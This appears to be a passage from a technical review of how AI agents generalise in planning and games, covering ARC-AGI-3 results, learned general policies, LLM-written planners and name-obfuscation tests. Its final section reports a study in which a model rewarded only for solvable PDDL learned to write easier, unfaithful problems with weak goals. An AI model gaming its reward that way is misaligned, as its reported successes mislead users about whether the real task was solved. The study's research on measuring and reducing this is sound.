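Some of the failures look like the one in Pong. In a game about catching butterflies, DDQN won the first four levels within 20,000 steps but couldn't win the fifth in a million, because its learned policy failed when the obstacles were slightly different. People and EMPA didn't have this problem. In a variant of another game, the player had to collect three keys instead of one to open the door. People and EMPA won every level within 2,000 steps, while DDQN took 800,000 steps to reach the third level and got no further.

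Tsividis and colleagues don't present the comparison with deep networks as an equal one. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when the networks were still acting mostly at random. EMPA, unlike the networks, began with a great deal of knowledge. It received a symbolic description of the objects, their positions and their contacts, so it didn't have to find them in an image. Its theories were also written in a subset of the language used to write the games, so the designers had largely ensured that it could express the right answer. EMPA's results show that an agent with this knowledge can learn about as fast as people, but they don't show how an agent could acquire the knowledge.

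EMPA needed its exploration and planning methods as well as its knowledge of objects. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration with occasional random actions, EMPA failed badly in games where the player must do several things before finding out how to win. Without its planning aids, it could not win even one level of some games.

In *What Is the Model in Model-Based Planning?*, Pouncy, Tsividis and Gershman (2021) gave the same planning method different representations of grid games and compared how each generalised to altered versions of the games. People's behaviour was closest to that of a planner whose rules referred to objects and relational categories. Such rules resemble the action rules of a PDDL domain.

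### Games that come without instructions

EMPA's designers gave it a language for the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can manage without one. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys and flowers, which removes much of the knowledge that helped people in the game with the door. They still rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion.

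Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the main idea, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. Later levels count for more, so the game's score partly reflects transfer within the game. A level's score is the human baseline number of actions divided by the agent's number, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Reasoning between actions doesn't count as an action, which suits an agent that thinks at length before each move.

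The Foundation had ten members of the public attempt each game and kept only games that at least two finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means somebody solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved but nothing extra for using few actions. They tried about nine games in a session, which gave them a chance to get used to the format.

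At launch, the best language model on the official test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Foundation stopped a model after five times the human number of actions, and a model that finished every level just inside that limit would have scored 4%. Slow but successful play therefore can't explain the low score, and the models were failing at almost everything beyond the easiest levels.

### How memory changed the scores

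By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Part of its difficulty came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The Decoder reported that in the official harness the model lost its reasoning after each action, like a player with only brief notes on why he made his last move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

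The next generation of models did far better under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The table adds newer results, with adapter scores from ARC Prize's results page and standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

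| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out the gap between the two columns. But the adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as the people who set the baseline could, and adds no advice about the games. The right-hand column is therefore fairer for comparing the model with people. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

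The Foundation tested a harness that its designers had built around particular games. On a variant of a public game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the skill in the first result may have come from the researchers who designed the harness, so that result is little evidence of how the model would cope with a new game.

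### What the successful agents do

GPT-6 Astra's method partly resembles EMPA's. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. EMPA's designers, by contrast, had to provide such a language.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues build the same cycle into the harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A language model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the ordinary way and 95.4% with this method, with no change to the model. The gain is somewhat overstated, because any game on which the model scored below 80 was run again at a higher reasoning setting, and the better score counted. The public games are also easier than the private ones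 used for official scores.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on an openly available model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested each hypothesis with a short series of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files it could consult later. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, so within a game the agent learned only through its files and the text in its context.

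Delfosse and colleagues' agents had to apply a policy fixed in training, whereas these agents can form a new theory when a game behaves unexpectedly. They also start with knowledge from vast amounts of text and code, much as people start with years of experience of objects and games. Their success is consistent with the Atari results, but it shows that some artificial agents can adapt to unfamiliar games. Not all current models can do this as well. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, scored 2.8%, although it solved 61.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test that provides examples and doesn't require exploration.

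It is less clear why people were so far ahead in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested whether the pictures were partly responsible. It converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings, and gave them to people and to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test. People did not take fewer steps than the model on the text versions. However, the test covered only five games, and the text versions were not exact isomorphs because they could not keep all of the spatial logic.

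The Foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same grids once it had a suitable harness. But that harness let the model process the grids with code, which may have made up for weak perception. If people did better partly because they saw the games as pictures, some of their apparent general ability to learn new rules was an advantage specific to that formulation.

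## One solution for every problem in a planning domain

Researchers in generalised planning look for general policies, which work for any number of objects and any goal in a domain, so that a planner doesn't have to start afresh on each new problem. The rules never change within a domain, which makes this easier than learning an unfamiliar video game. But the standard is stricter, because a policy that fails on even one instance isn't general.

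### A general policy for stacking blocks

Suppose a robot moves blocks one at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing stands on it, and can put it on the table or on another block with nothing on top. The goal specifies where every block must stand. A block is in place if it stands where the goal requires and every block below it does too. The policy uses two features, which are numbers the robot can work out in any state:

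- p is the number of blocks that are not in place.
- t is the number of those blocks that stand on another block.

It has two rules:

- If t is above 0, make any move that lowers t.
- If t is 0 and p is above 0, make any move that lowers p.

In a small instance, C stands on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top. No block is in place, so p is 3, and t is 1 because of C. Only putting C on the table lowers t. After that, only moving B onto C lowers p, and then only moving A onto B does, so the robot finishes in three moves.

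In a larger instance, A stands alone beside a tower that consists, from the bottom, of E, D, C and B. The goal is a single tower of A, B, C, D and E, again from the bottom. The same rules allow this run:

| Move | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 4 |
| B to the table | 2 | 4 |
| C to the table | 1 | 4 |
| D to the table | 0 | 4 |
| B onto A | 0 | 3 |
| C onto B | 0 | 2 |
| D onto C | 0 | 1 |
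| E onto D | 0 | 0 |

The policy always reaches the goal, because every allowed move lowers t + p and there is always an allowed move until then. But it can take more moves than necessary. Putting B straight onto A also lowers t, and a robot that always did this would need four moves instead of seven.

### Learning a policy from small problems

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025; first presented in 2023) tested whether standard reinforcement learning can find general policies from PDDL problems. A policy that picks actions by name can't carry over, since "put B on A" means nothing in an instance without those blocks. The paper's policy therefore chooses among the states that one action can reach, as the two rules above do.

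The state is a set of facts such as on(B, C), plus specially marked facts for the goal. A graph neural network stores 64 numbers for each object, all zero at first. In each of 30 rounds, it combines the numbers of the objects in each fact and uses the results to update those numbers. All facts with the same predicate (such as "on") share one learned function, so the network has the same number of adjustable weights for five blocks as for fifty. It uses the final numbers to compute a probability for each possible next state and V(s), an estimate of the steps left to the goal.

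Training adjusts both outputs with an actor-critic method. After a move from s to s′, the program computes

δ = 1 + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the estimate was 5 steps before the move and is 3 after it, δ is about −1 (the discount factor γ is 0.999). The move went better than expected, so training makes it more likely and lowers the estimate for s. If the estimate stays at 5, δ is about 1 and the move becomes less likely.

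Ståhlberg and colleagues trained policies on small instances and tested them on larger ones. In a domain where a robot carries balls between two rooms, for example, the training instances had up to nine balls and the test instances had 12 to 50. Across ten domains, the policies solved 192 of 220 test problems when they always chose the most probable state they hadn't yet visited. They solved all or nearly all of the problems in six domains, though in some of these only with a variant of the method that considers every possible next state in each update.

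The policy solved all 26 blocks problems with several towers. Where the shortest plans were known, it took 450 steps in total, two more than the minimum. This is better than theory might suggest, since finding shortest plans for blocks is NP-hard and nobody expects a compact policy to be optimal on every instance. However, these problems had at most 20 blocks.

The policy did poorly on Logistics, in which trucks and planes carry packages between cities. It solved 17 of 22 problems, but its plans were 77 times as long as the shortest ones. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the network, which can express only the properties expressible in a logic with two variables and counting. It can follow one chain of facts from a package to the city where its truck is, and another from the package to its destination city, but it can't check whether both chains end at the same city.

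They fixed this by adding a fact that states whether a package is in the right city. They also changed the objective from the fewest steps to the highest chance of reaching the goal without going in a circle, because finding the shortest plan is NP-hard here too. With both changes, the policy solved every Logistics problem, and its plans were only 11% longer than the shortest. The learning method did not cause the original problem, but people who understood the domain had to supply the missing fact.

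Two other failures had different causes. With 30 rounds, the network can't measure distances of more than 30 steps, so in one grid domain the agent didn't go to rewards further away than that. In another domain, a robot walks down a one-way corridor and must collect enough spanners on the way. Its policy failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training, apparently because training had included too few states from which the goal couldn't be reached.

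### Adding a planner's search

A learner that moves from one state to the next may never reach a distant goal. A planner that knows the rules can instead keep a list of all the states it has found and continue from the most promising one. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, used this kind of search during training. Each step earns −1, and the search always expands the pair of state and action with the highest score:

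f(s, a) = g(s) + 2Q(s, a)

Here g(s) is minus the number of steps so far, and Q is the learned estimate of the reward still to come. When the search finds a goal, the program records how many steps each pair on the path was from it. A pair five steps away then has a target of at least −5, whatever the network estimates. Better estimates shorten the next searches, which further improve the estimates.

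In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose among states several actions away. A short search from the current state drops any state that contains no fact new to that search. The policy picks one of the remaining states, and the agent carries out all the actions that lead there. A robot that delivers n packages one at a time on an open grid needs 2n such choices, however large the grid is.

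This search gets slow when there are many facts. With 100 suitcases and 100 rooms, there are 10,000 facts of the form in(suitcase, room). The abstracted version keeps one object in each fact and replaces the others with their types, so in(suitcase 7, room 12) becomes two facts, "suitcase 7 is in some room" and "some suitcase is in room 12". There are only 200 of these abstracted facts, and a state counts as new if it contains one that hasn't appeared before. Facts mentioned in the goal stay unchanged so that the search can still detect them.

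Both teams used the learning benchmark of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which has 90 test problems in each of ten domains. The largest blocks problem has 488 blocks, while the training problems had fewer than 30. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with LAMA, a strong classical planner, for comparison.

| Domain | LAMA | Trained with search, none in the test | Jumps with abstracted facts |
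|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Satellite | 100 | 61 | 98 |
| Rovers | 87 | 24 | 74 |
| Childsnack | 40 | 41 | 71 |
| Sokoban | 49 | 14 | 14 |
| Floortile | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| All ten domains | 65 | 62 | 74 |

Training with search did not raise the average on this benchmark, where an earlier learner that moved step by step and relabelled its failed attempts also solved 62%. It helped on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes that can get stuck. Out of 1,000 problems, the new policy solved 681 without search and the earlier one solved 309. Search guided by the learned estimates solved all 1,000 after examining 207 states on average, against 3,298 for an older learned method. Both methods took about 22 seconds per problem, because the graph network takes longer to evaluate each state. On the sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the new method never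 found a solution in training and solved none of the test problems, while two older methods solved them all.

Searching with the learned estimates sometimes made results worse. In the spanner domain, coverage fell from 100% to 27%. Aichmüller and colleagues explain that the network ranks the actions within one state well, but a search has to compare states from across the problem, and the network's scores for different states are less comparable on large problems.

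The jumping policy solved more problems than LAMA only when it combined a more compact input with abstracted facts. Feeding the reachable states to the network more compactly cut memory use from over 24 gigabytes to at most 4. Of the 900 problems, the policy solved 529 with the compact input alone, 457 with the abstracted facts alone, and 668 with both, while LAMA solved 586. The figure of 668 is somewhat optimistic because Aichmüller and colleagues tested five trained versions per domain and reported the best result. The policy also had up to 12 hours of training per run, whereas LAMA started from nothing on each problem.

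Neither method replaces search in Sokoban, which is so hard in general that no quick policy is likely to solve every instance. The hardest Childsnack problem is difficult simply because its first state has 46.7 million possible actions, and listing the actions in problems of this size can take ten minutes.

### Programs instead of networks

A general policy can also be an ordinary program. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write one Python program for each of 17 PDDL domains. The model first drafts a strategy in pseudocode and uses it to write plans for a few small problems. A checker finds the errors in those plans, and the model corrects the strategy before writing and debugging the program.

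With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved 82% of test problems on average. A standard planner solved 95% with the same limit of 45 seconds per problem, though the programs were usually much faster on problems that both solved. In 14 domains, the best program solved every test problem. The researchers read the code of these programs and confirmed that they solve any problem, of any size, that the domain's generator can produce, which is stronger evidence of generality than a test score. Writing the programs for all 17 domains cost about $5.50.

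Stein and colleagues also changed the wording of seven domains. In one, a ferry carrying cars became a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of problems in both versions, but only 35% when names like "action_1" replaced all the meaningful ones. In the ferry domain, the share solved fell from 100% to 1%, although the problem was formally the same. The average was equal for both sets of meaningful names, but results in some domains changed greatly. One rose from 33% to 100% and another fell from 33% to 0%, with only three runs of each.

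Stein's programs start from the full PDDL rules. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) withheld the rules and let coding agents experiment. Coding agents are language models that can run programs and edit files. In task and motion planning, a robot must decide both what to move and exactly how to move. For instance, whether it should clear a box out of the way depends on whether its gripper fits past the box.

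For each of 28 simulated environments, an agent received a description of the task, a basic Python installation and a simulator that it could reset and step through. It received no source code, symbols or ready-made skills. It could spend up to $20 on model use to produce one program, so all 28 programs together cost at most $560. The researchers then ran each program unchanged on 100 new instances, without a language model.

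In the 16 environments that came with a hand-engineered planner, the planners solved 47% of instances, while programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%, those by Claude Opus 5 82% and those by GPT-6 Astra 95%. In environments where the number of objects varied, Astra's programs took half a second of computing per instance and the planners took 29 seconds. The planners had the advantage of symbols and skills written by experts, but they could not practise in the environment.

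The agents used their access well. One needed the exact geometry of a robot arm, but the simulator didn't report the hand's position. The agent had the arm hold a cube, whose position was visible, and moved it around to calibrate a model of the arm, which cut the error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. When Opus 5 received the source code but could not run its own tests, its success rate over all 28 environments was 28%, compared with 84% for the agent that had both. The difference may be partly because the researchers switched off the model's extended thinking in the weaker condition.

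Some programs relied on the same kind of shortcut as the Pong agents. In a cube-sorting task, Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the object list, which worked with four cubes but failed on every instance with twenty. When agents could read the source code, they found the real rule, and the success rate rose from 43% to 95%. Tasks with many small objects were the hardest. Astra's programs succeeded on 14% of instances in a three-dimensional scooping task and 3% in a sweeping task.

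The test instances came from the same distribution as those the agents practised on, so this was a less demanding test of scaling to larger problems than the planning benchmark with its 488 blocks. Merler and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen benchmark code in training, though some of the strategies don't appear in any published solution that they know of.

### When nobody supplies the symbols

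A robot without a PDDL description can learn its own symbols. *Learning to Plan with Portable Symbols* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2018) starts with a robot that already has skills, such as going to a door it sees. From trial runs, the robot learns which states each skill can start in and which states it ends in. These correspond to preconditions and effects, and they are enough to calculate how likely a plan is to work. If the first skill has a 90% chance of being able to start, and the second can start from 80% of the states where the first ends, the two-step plan has a 72% chance of working.

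The robot learns symbols from its own point of view, because symbols tied to map coordinates would be useless in another building. From the robot's point of view, standing in front of a door looks much the same everywhere. It then adds a label for the particular door, as in InFrontOfDoor(2). In a new hotel, it would keep the rule that going through a door leads to a room and would only have to learn which door leads where.

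In a maze game with ladders, levers and locked doors, a robot with portable symbols needed fewer extra trials with each of the seven levels it went through, while one with level-specific symbols needed about the same number each time. With portable symbols, the number did not level off, probably because the robot explored at random. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) extended the method to objects in Minecraft, which the robot sorted into types by what its skills did to them. Doors and chests, for example, belong to different types because only doors can be toggled. Designers still had to provide the skills.

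Language models can write the whole world model as code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Tang, Key and Ellis in which a language model writes Python functions for what each action does and what earns reward. A planner then runs this code without calling the language model again. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder can move to a new environment by editing its program. Other systems start from written rules instead of experience. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites one that compiles a game's plain-language rules into a simulator for a planner.

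TheoryCoder, inspired by EMPA, adds PDDL on top of such a program. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote general actions such as move_to by hand and had a language model write the Python part after up to ten random moves. A classical planner might choose "move to the flag", and a second search then uses the Python model to find the key presses that achieve it. If the game doesn't respond as predicted, the language model receives the mismatches and corrects the code. On five levels of Sokoban, TheoryCoder called GPT-4o once and won them all, while OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner that had to plan every level directly, won one.

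*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) introduces TheoryCoder-2, which removes the need for handwritten actions. It writes its own PDDL from a description of the goal and a few unrelated examples, and keeps the PDDL for later levels. In the BabyAI grid world, it first practised picking up a key and unlocking a door. It then solved two of three levels that combined these skills, using about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each. Without its earlier work, it needed about 45,000 per level, and this difference is a direct measure of transfer. WorldCoder used about 120,000 and did worse, but it also ran on GPT-4o, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same method.

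TheoryCoder-2 needs a text description of the objects, and the form of that description affects whether the language model writes correct code. When the description listed "open_door" and "closed_door" as separate objects, the model wrote faulty code, such as code in which a door disappears once it is open. When the description listed one door with "closed" and "locked" as properties, the code was consistently correct.

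### Which changes each system handles

Here, a change of task means a new instance with the same rules or, in the last two rows, a new level whose details the system must learn.

| System | Change of access | Change of wording | Change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on PDDL problems | No, they need the rules to list the next states | Objects can have any names, but somebody must match up renamed predicates | New goals, starts and sizes |
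| Python programs written from PDDL | No, the model reads the rules | Often works with meaningful names, mostly fails with meaningless ones | New goals and sizes of the usual kind |
| Coding agents with a simulator | Yes, by experiment | Not tested | New instances, but a new kind of goal needs a new program |
| Portable symbols | Yes, if the robot has skills | Not tested | New layouts, after some relearning |
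| TheoryCoder-2 | Yes, from a text description of the state | Sensitive to how the text describes objects | New levels, with reuse of earlier code |

The table doesn't include a change of objective language because none of these researchers taught a system a task through rewards and then restated it as a goal, or the reverse. TheoryCoder-2 comes closest because it translates a plain-language goal into PDDL, but its tests measured transfer between levels, not between two statements of the same goal.

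## Language models given the same planning problem in other words

GPT-4o's planning programs solved far fewer problems when the names in the PDDL were meaningless. But GPT-4o is an older model, and writing a program for a whole domain is harder than solving one problem. Researchers have also asked newer models to plan for one problem at a time. Most of these models still solve fewer problems when the names are meaningless, though the drop is small for the best ones.

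### One action under two sets of names

The table gives the rule for picking up a suitcase twice, with its usual names and with random ones.

| | Usual names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up(s, x) | zk4(s, x) |
| Preconditions | robot-in(x), in(s, x), gripper-free | v9(x), m2(s, x), t6 |
| Adds | holding(s) | h3(s) |
| Deletes | in(s, x), gripper-free | m2(s, x), t6 |

As with the barge, a classical planner treats both versions alike because it uses names only to check whether two entries match. Before it applies zk4 to the suitcase in room A, it checks that v9(A), m2(suitcase, A) and t6 are in its list of current facts, just as it would check for the same three facts under their usual names.

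The usual names can help a language model, because it has learned from many sentences about picking things up. With random names, it has to work out from the preconditions alone that the robot must be in the same room as the suitcase. Misleading names may be harder still. Mystery Blocksworld, a well-known test described in *AlgoPilot* (2026), is the block-stacking domain with names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". Older models failed it almost completely. *EvoPlan* (2026) cites results in which GPT-4o solved 34% of ordinary blocks problems and none of those with misleading or random names.

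### Competition problems with obscured names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated this kind of test with stronger models and harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest blocks problem had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL text, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. They compared the models with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes per problem. The strongest of these, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

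| Solver | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any planner when the names were meaningful, but three fewer than Scorpion Maidu when they were random. Its lead depended on the choice of domains. It solved 44 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. It attempted each problem only once, so chance could account for part of its drop with random names, and in one domain it solved four more problems with random names than with meaningful ones. Chance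 is unlikely to explain the much larger drops of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, even with random names, it recognised four of the eight domains, including blocks and Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. People often fail to recognise a puzzle this way when it comes in a new story. The model never recognised the other four domains. But it solved seven fewer problems with random names in both the recognised and the unrecognised group, so recognition doesn't explain why it did so well with them.

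Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. This extra reasoning partly made up for the lack of meaningful names, so the number of solved problems understates their effect. People likewise solved the harder monster stories in the end but took much longer. The leading models are now a generation newer, and if the trend has continued, random names probably hurt their performance less than they hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

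Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. Each planner ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and solved many problems in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics cards. Somebody also has to check a model's plans, because a model, unlike a planner, doesn't guarantee that they are valid. Anyone who already has a problem in PDDL therefore has little reason to replace a planner that can solve it.

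Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested models on the same 40 blocks problems with none, half or all of the names replaced. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. It never declined to answer, but with names replaced it wrote more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. Long plans weren't the cause, because no problem needed more than ten actions. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 40 problems.

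*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole description of a blocks problem with one about a graph. Each tower of blocks becomes a chain of nodes leading out from a central node, which stands for the table, and the actions change the links between nodes. Gemini 3 Pro solved ordinary blocks problems with more than 100 blocks in the goal, but in the graph version it began to fail at about 90 and failed consistently after 150.

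When Bohnet and colleagues also made the towers taller and more numerous, the model again began making mistakes at smaller sizes in the graph version than with blocks. The unfamiliar description made the model less reliable on moderate-sized problems, but it still solved larger problems in that version than it ever did with blocks.

### A hard problem in several stories

Putting a problem into a new story changes the meaning of its words instead of removing it, as random names do. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) tested language models on three optimisation problems, each told through several stories. The problems are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. They are not planning problems, but each instance has the same solution in every story.

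One of the three is graph colouring. Linked nodes must have different colours, and the aim is to use as few colours as possible. A small example has four nodes, with links between 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. Two colours are enough, one for nodes 1 and 2 and another for 3 and 4. In one of the stories, a teacher has to put four students into as few groups as possible while keeping friends apart. The pairs of friends are students 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4, so the same division solves it.

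The table shows how often two models found the best solution to randomly generated instances. The first figure in each cell is for the textbook version and the second is the average for three everyday stories.

| Problem | GPT-4o, reasoning in text | GPT-4o, writing code for a solver | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60%, 55% | 56%, 12% | 100%, 97% |
| Knapsack (choosing items under a weight limit) | 50%, 48% | 89%, 82% | 63%, 62% |
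| Travelling salesman (finding the shortest round trip) | 37%, 28% | 86%, 49% | 35%, 23% |

The stories lowered GPT-4o's performance most when it only had to translate the problem into code for an exact solver. The solver finds the best answer to whatever the code describes, so the drop must have come from the translation. Llama 3.1, however, wrote better colouring code for the stories than for the textbook version (35% against 14%). DeepSeek-R1's code did slightly better on the stories for two of the problems and about six points worse on the third.

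People who didn't think of the fortress story usually solved the tumour problem once they had a hint. Duchnowski and colleagues gave a similar hint to the models that weren't trained to reason at length, telling them which textbook problem the task resembled. This closed the gap in only a few conditions, so noticing the resemblance was apparently not the main difficulty for these models.

A small change to the rule could lower a model's success rate more than any of the stories did. In one version of graph colouring, nodes without a link, rather than linked nodes, had to have different colours. Duchnowski and colleagues changed the links so that the correct answer stayed the same, but GPT-4o's success rate fell from 60% to under 1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 38%. GPT-4o seems to have rarely failed by mistaking the altered rule for the usual one, since about 10% of its wrong answers across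 the three problems would have been right under the usual rule.

### Training with a plan checker

These tests used models as their developers had released them. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from 2025, to copy a planner's solutions to problems from ten domains. The model has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1. After training, it wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but it solved none of 500 problems from two other domains. On those 500, it mostly wrote actions that the rules allowed, but it went round in loops and didn't reach the goal.

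Copying teaches a model to reproduce one particular plan, even when others would do. Belcamino and colleagues therefore also trained a version by reinforcement learning, with a plan checker supplying the reward. The model wrote three plans for each problem, and each plan earned:

- 1 if it reached the goal
- 0.1 if every action was allowed but the plan missed the goal
- −0.1 if an action's preconditions didn't hold
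- 0 if the checker couldn't read it

Training then made plans with an above-average reward more likely. If the three plans receive rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so the model becomes more likely to produce the first and less likely to produce the other two. If all three get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. An untrained model almost never got the full reward, so the researchers first trained it to copy planner solutions for one pass through the data.

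This version solved 78.1% of problems in the familiar domains and again none in the new ones. Rewarding the model for reaching the goal, instead of training it to copy plans, therefore did not help it transfer. The result may not hold for larger models or for training on more than ten domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved problems in all eight competition domains, though it may have seen similar ones in training.

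Belcamino and colleagues also varied the form of the training problems. A model trained on problems with random names, different for every problem, solved 71.4% of the test problems in the familiar domains. The test problems had random names too, so this result measures how well the model learned without meaningful names, not whether it could transfer from one set of names to another.

Another model learned to write plans without step numbers and brackets, and solved 72.2% of the problems. It solved only 4% of the blocks problems, compared with 90% for the model using the standard format. A version trained with the plan checker used the same compact format and solved 92% of them. However, results for single domains are unreliable. The ordinary model's score on blocks went from 96% to 50% and then up to 90% over three passes through the training data.

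An agent that uses software tools faces a related change when a command is renamed or its output has a new layout. The experiment with plan formats is only weak evidence about this, because each model was trained on the format it was tested on. A direct test would train an agent by reinforcement learning with one set of commands, then test it with the commands renamed or rearranged but still doing the same things. Testing the same model on both sets before training would show whether training made it more dependent on the original commands. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are not evidence about renamed commands, because the harnesses differed in what earlier information they kept available to the model.

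### Translating the task for a planner

A designer can also have the language model translate a plain description into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. Any plan the planner returns is certain to be valid for the PDDL it receives, but that PDDL may not describe the intended task.

Suppose the model translates the suitcase task and leaves robot-in(x) out of the preconditions for picking up. The planner then finds a plan with three actions instead of five: pick up the suitcase in A while standing in B, move to C, and drop it. The plan is valid for the PDDL, but the real robot closes its gripper on nothing. If the model mistakenly writes that the suitcase starts in C, the planner reports success with an empty plan.

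Such errors become a greater problem when a model learns from the planner's success, because it can earn the reward by writing an easier problem than the one it received. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four planning domains without human-written PDDL. When the only reward was for PDDL that the planner could solve, the model succeeded on 39.8% of test problems, but its PDDL also matched the task on only 25.6%, so 35.7% of its successes solved the wrong problem. The most common fault was a goal that was too weak.

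To reduce these errors, Zhang and colleagues had the same model play three roles:

1. The Actor writes the PDDL. It earns 1 if the planner can solve it, plus 0.3 times a score from the Judge.
2. The Judge gives the PDDL a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the planner is to solve it, and learns from the planner's actual result.
3. If the planner fails, the Editor reads the error messages and makes up to five repairs. It earns 1 for a final success, minus 0.1 for each repair.

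With all three roles, the system solved 70.8% of problems. Its solutions were also faithful to the task in 66.3% of problems, so only 6.4% of its successes were for the wrong problem. Repairs accounted for much of the rise in solved problems, since the Actor's first attempts solved 46.2%.

No part of the reward depends on faithfulness, so it is less clear why the successes became more faithful. A Judge that predicted the planner perfectly would give every solvable version a score of 1, whether or not it matched the task. The actual Judge gave faithful versions 0.76 on average and solvable but unfaithful ones 0.48. The method may therefore work because of the Judge's errors. Perhaps the Judge scores unfaithful PDDL lower because it often resembles PDDL that fails.

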